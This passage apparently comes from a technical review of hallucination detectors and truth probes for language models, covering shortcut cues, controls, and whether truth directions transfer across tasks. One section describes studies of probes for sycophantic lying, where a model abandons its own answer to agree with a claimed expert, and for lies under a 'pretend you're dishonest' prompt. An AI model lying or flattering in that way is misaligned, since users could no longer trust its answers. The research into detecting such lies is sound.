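ChatGPT wrote most of HaluEval's false answers to order, so they may differ from the correct ones in style as well as in truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how far wording alone would get a detector. Their control represents a text by its TF-IDF vector, which has one entry for each word. The entry is larger if the word is frequent in that text and smaller if many other texts contain it. The control then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of the hallucinated answer and the reference answer:

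$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

A classifier that uses no language model had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar score on HaluEval is picking up phrasing rather than hallucination. Their own detector, DRIFT, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model generated the answers itself.

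The control is not a fair comparison for a detector that receives only one answer. The formula as printed gives a single number for each pair of answers, so it cannot rank one above the other. To reach 0.98, the control presumably compares each answer with the correct reference answer. In the HaluEval question about a road in Kentucky, "U.S. Highway 60" matches the reference perfectly, but a detector that receives only "U.S. Highway 70" cannot identify it as wrong from the wording.

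Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify the control by stating that prompts with supplied answers contain both the correct and the false answer, which a detector could in principle compare. But they also describe taking hidden states from a prompt followed by one response, and their version of SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. If the prompt revealed the label, a probe trained on labels should probably have scored higher.

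The detectors that did well on HaluEval use more of the answer than SAPLMA, which uses only the last token. DRIFT and the regression on three joined layers both average the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, and they scored 0.96 and 0.95. A logistic regression on statistics of the token probabilities, with no hidden states, scored 0.87. This pattern could come from a difference in style that runs through the whole answer. It could also come from a real sign of error at the exact answer tokens, which Orgad and colleagues found more informative than the last token.

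Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. But two methods can have the same AUROC and still rank different answers correctly. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scored 0.73 and the control 0.69, so DRIFT should count as suspect under their rule, but they describe its score as evidence of a real internal signal.

They also report that the control explains 81% of the variation in AUROC on the benchmarks with supplied answers. Their results table doesn't support this. The control has only one value per benchmark, so it can't explain why methods on the same benchmark differ, and on HaluEval their AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00. Even if the control matched the four benchmark averages perfectly, it would explain only about 5% of the variation in the table.

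The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence, but it has several possible causes. Answers the model generates itself lack ChatGPT's style, but they also contain different mistakes and need new labels. A model's hidden states may also differ between its own mistakes and another model's. The 0.96 is uncertain too, because the paper's scores for DRIFT on HaluEval's supplied answers range from 0.64 to 0.96.

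### Answer length

A fairer control would use the same input as the detector, the text of one answer. The simplest such control is the answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73 in answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Wrong answers tended to be longer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the answers.

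For Mistral-7B, answer length scored an average of 0.69 over the three datasets, the same as EigenScore, which needs ten sampled answers. EigenScore was also strongly correlated with length (0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B), so it may partly measure length. Refusals may partly explain why length predicts hallucination, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations and a refusal is usually a full sentence, while a correct answer to a trivia question may be two words long. Hallucinated answers are also longer than correct ones in HaluEval, so length is a plausible cue there too.

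Length can be evidence of hallucination. If each sentence of a summary has an independent 5% chance of containing an error, a two-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-sentence summary has about a 40% chance. A detector that used length would correctly rate the longer summary as more likely to contain an error, but it couldn't tell which of two equally long summaries was more likely to contain one.

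A labelling rule can also create the cue. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is two words long, and a model includes both words, in order, in an answer of $n$ words. The recall is 1 and the precision is $2/n$, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot (2/n)}{1 + 2/n} = \frac{4}{n+2}$$

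This drops below 0.3 when $n$ reaches 12, so the rule labels every such correct answer of twelve or more words as a hallucination. EigenScore's AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open was 0.87 with ROUGE-L labels but only 0.67 with GPT-4o mini's labels.

### The word "not"

The sentences that Azaria and Mitchell used to develop SAPLMA contain few negations. To test whether this matters, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 60 layers, using three late layers and keeping the best of ten probes for each test. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes' accuracy was 0.81–0.83. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 0.37–0.41. For statements about companies, it fell from 0.72–0.77 to 0.43–0.56.

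The probe's accuracy of 0.37 on negated statements about scientific facts means that it tends to get them backwards. A misplaced threshold does not explain this result, because about half of the statements were true, and a probe that gave them all the same label would have an accuracy near 0.5.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such a probe might detect a property like "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false and get about half of them right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do worse, because it would treat "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" like "The earth orbits the sun". If it had an accuracy of 0.82 on ordinary statements, it would have 0.18 on their negations. The real probes' accuracy on negated statements falls between these two cases, so they seem to respond partly to whether the things in the sentence belong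 together.

Training on negations helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original topics, including the scientific facts themselves, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 0.53 and 0.60. The negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could get all of them wrong and still fit the training data well.

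They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. CCS trains a probe without labels, using pairs of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If $p$ is the probability of truth that the probe outputs, training minimizes the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term gets smaller as the outputs become more confident. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. A probe that recognized truth could bring both terms to zero, but so could a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one, even though it would be right only half the time.

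Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly learned to detect whether a statement contained a negation. Their accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 of being true, and negated statements 0.04. At the eighth-to-last layer, they didn't separate the two groups this way, but their accuracy was still 50%.

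Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this outcome by subtracting each group's average from its hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't work. One reason may be that the results they report in detail come from a probe that is a small neural network. After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score before the logistic function is the same constant $b$ in both groups, so the probe cannot score all the ordinary statements above zero and all the negated ones below. A neural network can still tell the groups apart by other differences, such as how widely their hidden states spread.

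Their broader argument, which does not depend on negation, is that researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence. Such statements, if true, also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up and found in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties would score well, and no choice of training data can rule out all of them. Checking for consistency between a statement and its negation doesn't help either. If most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation, so a probe for popular belief could satisfy both terms of the CCS penalty. TruthfulQA is useful here because its questions target misconceptions, which are widely believed but false.

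### Do stronger models handle negation better?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some language models represent the truth of ordinary and negated statements inconsistently, and that this is to blame rather than the probes, since no simple probe can make up for it. To check this, they trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about a topic and tested them on their negations, using eight Llama models and six topics.

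With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. The four kinds of probe differed little in the stronger models, which supports the view that the choice of model matters more than the choice of probe.

"Success" meant only that the average AUROC was above 0.5, so these counts don't show that a probe would be useful on negated statements. Training and test statements also covered the same facts. The stronger models are newer as well as larger, apart from Llama-2-13B, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training.

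Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe could find a truth direction where none exists. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. This rules out cues that survive in any random mixture of the input words, but not cues that the model learned to represent, such as whether two words usually go together.

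The choice of layer also affects whether a probe works on unfamiliar data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. All the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that in almost every pairing of a true statement with a false one, they scored the false one as more likely to be true. The probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

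Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues describe layer 12 as transitional, because a direction that reverses with negation still explains as much of the truth-related variation there as one that doesn't. Probes on slightly later layers might therefore have succeeded on more than four topics. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 out of 60, so an early layer cannot explain their results.

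A model's hidden states may contain the truth about negated statements even when the model answers wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and in versions further trained as assistants. In every model, probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, and the further training fixed their answers. These models mainly had trouble using the information rather than representing it. A probe trained only on ordinary statements could still miss this information.

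Probes therefore don't always fail on negated statements. But a high score on ordinary statements is not enough to tell whether a probe will handle negated ones, since the early-layer probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that failed on negation were nearly perfect on ordinary statements.

### A failure that these cues do not explain

Detectors trained only on RAGTruth's question task scored 0.51 or less on SQuAD, although LLaMA-2 7B answered both sets of questions from short passages. None of the cues above explains this well. The detectors can't have learned to spot business descriptions, because their training data contained none. The answers don't mix two writers' styles, because LLaMA-2 7B wrote all of them. Negation is also unlikely to be the cause, since SQuAD mostly asks for names, dates and short phrases.

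A detector that relies on a shortcut can still transfer well if the same cue goes with hallucination in both datasets. On SQuAD, answer length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If LLaMA-2 7B's longer answers were also more often wrong in both datasets, a detector that had learned to distrust long answers should have scored well above chance, the opposite of the actual result.

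The ceiling on SQuAD may also reflect shortcuts. The logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69 on LLaMA-2 7B's answers, no higher than answer length scored on the other two models' answers. Those answers had different labels, so the comparison is only a reason to check how well length predicts hallucination in the LLaMA-2 7B answers.

Dubanowska and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to transfer between the two question sets to cues specific to a task or dataset, but they don't identify one. This explanation is weak because an unidentified cue could account for any failure. The detectors would get the same scores if they had learned a real sign of error that takes a different form in SQuAD.

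### Controls for shortcuts

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a plain linear probe and with naive classifiers built from features of the training set, like the one that flags business descriptions. For RAGTruth, they also want separate scores for each task, which Niu and colleagues reported when they introduced the dataset. A detector should also pass logical tests, such as those for negation, and should try to mark the incorrect part of an answer. RAGTruth has word-level labels, so it can be used to test whether a detector does this. A detector that has only learned to recognize the task cannot identify the incorrect words.

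Hussain and Kantarcioglu add two statistical checks for high scores. They resample the test answers 1,000 times to get a confidence interval, and they shuffle the test labels 30 times to confirm that the AUROC falls to 0.5. Neither check can show whether a detector relies on a shortcut. Resampling measures how much the score varies with the sample of answers from one dataset, and shuffled labels give an average AUROC of 0.5 for any detector, even one that only recognizes JSON. Shuffling the labels within each task would be more informative, because the classifier that flags every business description would keep its AUROC of 0.712, showing that its score comes entirely from identifying the task.

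To control for wording, researchers could train a simple classifier on surface features of the same single answers that the detector receives. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) applies this idea to the related problem of recognizing AI-written text, using a logistic regression on 27 features such as sentence length and punctuation frequency. On three collections of scientific text, four formatting features alone, including line breaks and curly quotation marks, gave an AUROC of at least 0.94. Putting the texts into a uniform format lowered the full classifier's F1 by 0.20 to 0.27 on these collections, but by less than 0.03 on the seven others. The same two steps would show how much of HaluEval a detector could solve from style alone, without giving the control classifier an answer key.

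These controls only catch cues that someone has thought of. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore also recommend training or tuning each detector on one dataset and testing it on another. They recommend this even for methods without trained weights, such as ReDeEP, because the settings of these methods can also depend on the dataset. This can expose a cue nobody has identified, but it will miss any cue that both datasets share, and many question sets may share length as a cue.

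## Whether a model has one general truth direction

Detectors trained on RAGTruth's questions failed on SQuAD, and no known shortcut explains the failure well. Another possibility is that a model's errors leave different traces in its hidden states on different tasks. A general truth direction would be a single direction along which correct answers score higher than false ones on every task. Some researchers conclude from failed transfer that language models have no such direction. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

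1. If a general truth direction existed, a probe trained on one task would find it and would therefore work on other tasks.
2. Probes trained on one task fail on other tasks.
3. So there is no general truth direction.

Most of the evidence concerns the second step, which is often true but has clear exceptions. The first step is weaker because training finds whatever direction best separates the answers in the training data, and that direction may be mostly specific to the task even if a general one exists.

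### Seven question sets

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for this conclusion in detail in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to label the answers. The datasets cover general facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and math problems (SVAMP and GSM8K), and also include SQuAD. Their main results come from linear probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for an earlier layer, the preceding token, and two other models.

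Probes trained on any of the three general-knowledge sets worked on the other two. Probes transferred poorly to or from the biomedical and math sets, and most other transfers lost a lot of accuracy compared with a probe trained on the target dataset. The probe directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

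This correlation means that cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer loss. The reported p-value (0.00004) matches a test on 42 independent points, but seven datasets give only 21 distinct cosines, and each dataset appears in many pairs, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Azizian and colleagues say the low similarity causes the failures, but a correlation can't establish that.

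"Orthogonal" is also too strong a word for these directions. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and about 95% of random pairs of directions in a space that large have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more similar than expected by chance.

Two other findings are only weak evidence against a common truth direction. Most pairs of sparse probes trained by Azizian and colleagues shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used, but sparse probes can transfer without any overlap, as the neuron classifiers for BioASQ and NQ-Open did. A two-dimensional map of the hidden states also showed that answers cluster by task more than by correctness. A common direction could still exist, because shifting every answer in a dataset by the same vector doesn't change how a linear probe ranks those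 answers.

Their tests on held-out tasks are more informative. They trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and it did substantially worse than the seventh dataset's own probe in every case. They then asked whether the missing direction could be built from the other six. Given the six probes' weight vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_6$, they restricted the new probe to the form

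$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i$$

and used labelled answers from the target dataset to choose the six coefficients. Even with this help, the combined probe did worse than an unrestricted one. At least part of what predicts errors on each dataset therefore lies outside the directions found on the others. A more flexible detector, in which 16 small neural networks specialize in different inputs, did no better on held-out tasks than a linear probe.

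The held-out probes were still somewhat better than guessing. In a separate experiment, Azizian and colleagues set the threshold for accepting an answer as correct by three methods, with the aim of accepting at most 30% of wrong answers:

| Method for setting the threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 52% | 0.59 |
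| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% | 0.66 |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 24% | 0.58 |

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold, to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The strictest method kept the error rate well below that limit, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. The last column is computed from the other two.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

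Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They fed these to Llama-3.3-70B as supplied answers and trained a linear probe on each type, using the layer-33 hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. Each probe worked well on the other four types, with the definitional probe, for example, scoring 0.99 on empirical statements.

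Shared wording could explain some of this. Gemini, a Google model, wrote four of the five sets and made the false statements with the same few kinds of edit, such as adding "not" or changing a number. The ethical set came from an existing dataset and had a different format, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong. Transfer to and from that set was also good, so the shared edits can't be the whole explanation.

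Two sets of lies were much harder for probes trained on the five truth types, which scored only about 0.55 on both. In the first set, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, a user who claims to be an expert states an answer to a science question, and the model abandons its own earlier answer to agree. In the second, which they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person". The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies.

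The labels in the second set are reversed, with every true statement counted as a lie, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score close to 0 on it. The ordinary probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor the new labels under this prompt. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so it had partly learned to recognize literal truth with the sign flipped. A hallucination detector should flag false statements whatever the user expects, so for that purpose this result reflects mismatched labels as much as a failure of transfer.

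A truth probe can transfer well to a different subject and task, yet poorly to a longer version of the statements it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25 it averaged 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in, including negated statements and pairs of facts. But a probe trained on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The two kinds of statement have almost the same wording, but the model can check the short list by comparing two facts, while it has to count to check the longer one.

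Probes fail to transfer between many pairs of tasks, but they do transfer between others. These exceptions rule out the view that every task has its own unrelated truth direction, but they don't show that one direction covers all tasks.

### When two directions count as similar

The exceptions also raise doubts about using cosines as evidence. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, even for pairs that transferred well, such as definitional and empirical truth. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the target data vary along it. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ it is

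$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target data, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers vary together. If every number varied equally and independently, this would be the ordinary cosine.

An example with two numbers shows how different the measures can be. Suppose that in the target data the first number has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. But the second number barely varies, so it has little effect on either probe's scores. The weighted cosine is

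$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 \cdot 100 + 3 \cdot (-3) \cdot 1}{100 + 9} = \frac{91}{109} \approx 0.83$$

and the two probes do rank most answers in a similar order. An answer at (10, 1) gets 13 from A and 7 from B, and an answer at (−10, 1) gets −7 and −13.

Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit explains less than it seems to, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same target answers. If the target's own probe works well, and a transferred probe's scores correlate closely with its scores, the transferred probe must work well too.

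Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for correct and false target answers, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

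where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. (The second formula also assumes that the target's own probe is close to the best possible one and separates the groups very well.) Both quantities depend only on $s$, and their curves bend in similar ways. A probe with $s = 1$ has a weighted cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and one with $s = 2$ has 0.71 and 0.92. The straight line that fits best near $s = 0$ would predict 0.75 and 0.90.

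The relationship held for three models and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying the topic of a news story. On a group of such general language tasks, the ordinary cosine explained only 6% of the variation. The weighted cosine's fit was looser, at 79%, when the target's direction was the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled target answers, which could be used to measure transfer directly, so it is useful here mainly for showing that a low ordinary cosine doesn't imply poor transfer.

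That matters for two other papers that attribute failed transfer to orthogonal directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used supplied answers from ARC-Challenge, the exam questions of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which are all multiple-choice or paired-answer benchmarks. They computed a direction for each benchmark by subtracting the average hidden state of the false answers from that of the correct ones. In two small models, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15, though in a third model, Gemma-2-2B, the directions overlapped somewhat. They argue that near-orthogonality explains why the ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA. But the ARC direction did transfer to related MMLU subjects, where it picked the right answer 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the model's own token probabilities. If it also transferred in the two models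 with near-orthogonal directions, then transfer can work even when directions are nearly orthogonal.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA's supplied answers and tested them on school science questions, commonsense questions and fact-checking claims. Average scores for eight models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Scores on HaluEval were lower, between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues describe the failure as "one of orientation, not of absence" and report that the absolute cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08.

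They are right that HaluEval's hidden states contain a usable signal, but near-orthogonality in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the lowest scores. By the formulas above, an AUROC of 0.18 corresponds to a weighted cosine of roughly −0.54, so such a probe would rank HaluEval's answers largely in reverse. This could happen if both probes responded to a cue, such as answer style, that goes with correct answers in one dataset and false ones in the other.

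### A direction that one task does not reveal

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their domains together, including the two sets of lies. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. If so, the first step of the argument is wrong, and failed transfer can't show that there is no general direction.

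This result is compatible with that of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes failed on the seventh dataset after training only on the other six. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had labelled examples of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying in its training data. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. In both studies, a single direction works fairly well on all the tasks used to train it.

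A simplified example shows how the two results can both occur. Suppose that on every task, correct and false answers differ by 1 unit along a shared axis and by 3 units along an axis that matters only for that task. Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe for the first task has a weight of 1 on the shared axis and 3 on the task's own axis. Only the shared axis helps on the second task, so the gap between average scores is 1, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 3.16$, and $s$ is 0.32. The first row of the table gives the AUROC for this probe and for the sum of the two tasks' probes. The second row repeats the calculation with no shared axis.

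| | One probe, own task | One probe, other task | Sum of both probes, either task | Sum of both probes, third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared difference | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Nothing shared | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a general direction exists, and the shared axis alone would score 0.76 on every task, including new ones. But a probe trained on one task relies mostly on that task's own axis, which separates the answers better, so the probe barely works on other tasks.

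In the second row, the tasks have nothing in common, yet the sum of the two probes scores 0.93 on both. A jointly trained probe that works on all its training tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a direction, because it may just be several task-specific directions added together. Azizian and colleagues found that their jointly trained probe performed about as well as a probe made by summing the weights of the seven separate probes.

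They see this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But seven identical directions would add up to the same direction and work just as well. Only directions that point against each other would interfere.

Transfer to a new task is better evidence of a shared direction, because a probe can't learn a component specific to data it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their five truth types share something, since a probe trained on any one of them works on the other four. They have much weaker evidence that sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies share it. Cho and colleagues report successful transfer to held-out datasets after training on several others, but they used supplied answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues used generated ones.

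Ying and colleagues also tested the first step of the argument more directly. They removed from the hidden states all the information a linear probe could use to classify one truth type, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe was still nearly perfect on the type it was trained on, but it now transferred to some types and failed completely on others. A near-perfect score on the training task therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a general direction, because narrower directions can produce the same score.

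In a second experiment, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading scenario. After removing several such directions, and others common to smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own domain but were close to chance on the rest. From this they describe a "spectrum" in which some of a model's directions work broadly, some work for a few domains and some work for only one.

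### What the joint probe detects

Even a direction that works on all these domains may not be a direction for truth, as the expectation-inverted data show. True statements count as honest under an ordinary prompt, but as lies when the model is instructed to pretend to be dishonest. Let $d$ be the average difference between the hidden states of true and false statements under the ordinary prompt, and suppose the instruction left this difference unchanged. The average difference between honest and dishonest statements would then be $d$ under the ordinary prompt and $-d$ under the instruction. To score honest statements higher on average in both cases, a probe with weights $w$ would need both $w \cdot d$ and $-w \cdot d$ to be positive, which is impossible.

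The joint probe did work on both, so the instruction must change how the model represents true and false statements. The probe scores true statements as more honest under the ordinary prompt and false ones as more honest under the inverted prompt. That may be useful for catching lies as Ying and colleagues define them, but anyone using the probe to catch false statements would get the wrong ranking under the inverted prompt.

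There is also little sign that the model uses the general direction when it answers questions. Ying and colleagues added various directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions, because several came from sets of plain facts and the questions asked for plain facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output.

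How widely a truth direction works can also change during a model's development. After a chat model learns to predict text, further training teaches it to follow instructions and please users. Before this further training, probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both Llama-3.1-8B and the 70B model. In the finished chat models, they scored 0.59 and 0.62. The two Qwen models that Ying and colleagues tested showed this drop only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the effect may depend on how researchers train the probe. If the effect is real, a finding about how general truth directions are in one version of a model may not hold for another version.

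### Kinds of hallucination or kinds of data

Lee and colleagues propose that truth directions differ because each kind of hallucination has its own. They used supplied answers from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, a set of conversations in which replies should stick to a given text. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a logistic regression probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952 on new answers from the dataset it was trained on. A single direction, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers, scored 0.834 on its own. After they removed that direction from the hidden states, a retrained probe scored 0.499.

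Almost any dataset would produce this drop, so it does not prove their claim that the direction is necessary. Removing the difference between the averages for correct and hallucinated answers makes those averages equal. Every weighted sum of the remaining numbers then has the same average for both groups, so $s$ is zero for every linear probe and the expected AUROC is about 0.5. The comparison between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative because it shows that the simple difference between averages gives about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over chance.

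These differences between averages varied a lot in direction from one dataset to another. The cosines between them ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 in absolute value, with an average of 0.12. Lee and colleagues considered two explanations. The datasets might contain different kinds of hallucination, or they might differ in incidental ways, such as prompt format and labelling. To decide between these explanations, they divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and computed a direction for each half. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.12 between datasets. Lee and colleagues conclude that the directions vary between datasets mainly because the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination.

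The test can't separate the two explanations. Both halves of TruthfulQA contain the same kind of hallucination, but they also have the same prompt format, authors and labelling rule, so the cosine would be high under either explanation. A better test would change either the kind of hallucination or these dataset features and hold the other constant.

Their own pilot on TruthfulQA comes close to doing this, because it kept the same questions and changed the answers from supplied to generated. The direction found using supplied answers scored only 0.477 on generated ones, and the two directions had a cosine of −0.095. Switching from supplied to generated answers therefore changed the direction as much as switching datasets did, even though the questions invited the same kind of mistake.

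The pilot covered only one model and 817 answers, of which 370 were hallucinated. The standard error at chance is about 0.02, so 0.477 is consistent with no transfer but doesn't indicate a reversed ranking. Lee and colleagues don't report a ceiling for probe performance on the generated answers, so those hallucinations may have been hard for any probe to detect. The model's own mistakes may also differ in kind from the human-written false answers in TruthfulQA. But the result shows that a near-zero cosine is not enough to infer a different kind of hallucination.

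Poulis and colleagues found a similar effect without changing the statements. They trained one set of probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal in many layers. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, so the main change came from asking the model to judge the statement. When transferred between the two formats, probes for single facts lost a lot of accuracy only at certain layers, while probes for counting lost accuracy more consistently.

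These two results suggest that directions depend heavily on how researchers present the text to the model. The kind of hallucination may also have an effect. RAGTruth could help measure this second effect, because its annotators distinguished statements that contradict the source from statements that only add to it. Researchers could compute a direction for each type within a single task, using the same model, prompt format and annotators.

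Lee and colleagues also used 500 labelled examples to adapt a probe to a new dataset. For Mistral-7B, the adapted probes averaged 0.70 across the six pairs of datasets, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the target. The adapted probes had less than half of the fully trained probes' advantage over chance, although Lee and colleagues call the result a rapid recovery.

### An argument from logic

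Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that a perfect truth probe is impossible in principle. Jansma adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. Take the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the sentence is true, the probe labels it false, and if it is false, the probe labels it true, so the probe is wrong either way. The same problem arises for any probe that the language can describe, including non-linear ones. Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 solves the simplest version, because the paradoxical sentence can get 0.5. But the problem returns with a sentence like "This sentence's score is below 0.5".

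This shows that no such probe can be right about every sentence, but it doesn't limit a probe's accuracy on sentences that don't refer to the probe. Jansma trained a small probe on 120 sentences with Qwen3.5-4B, and it classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. Its scores were erratic only on the paradoxical sentences. The answers in RAGTruth, SQuAD and the other benchmarks are about restaurants, treaties and trivia, not the probe that scores them, so a probe that failed only on Jansma's paradoxical sentences would transfer almost perfectly between these datasets.

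## Whether detectors read uncertainty instead of error

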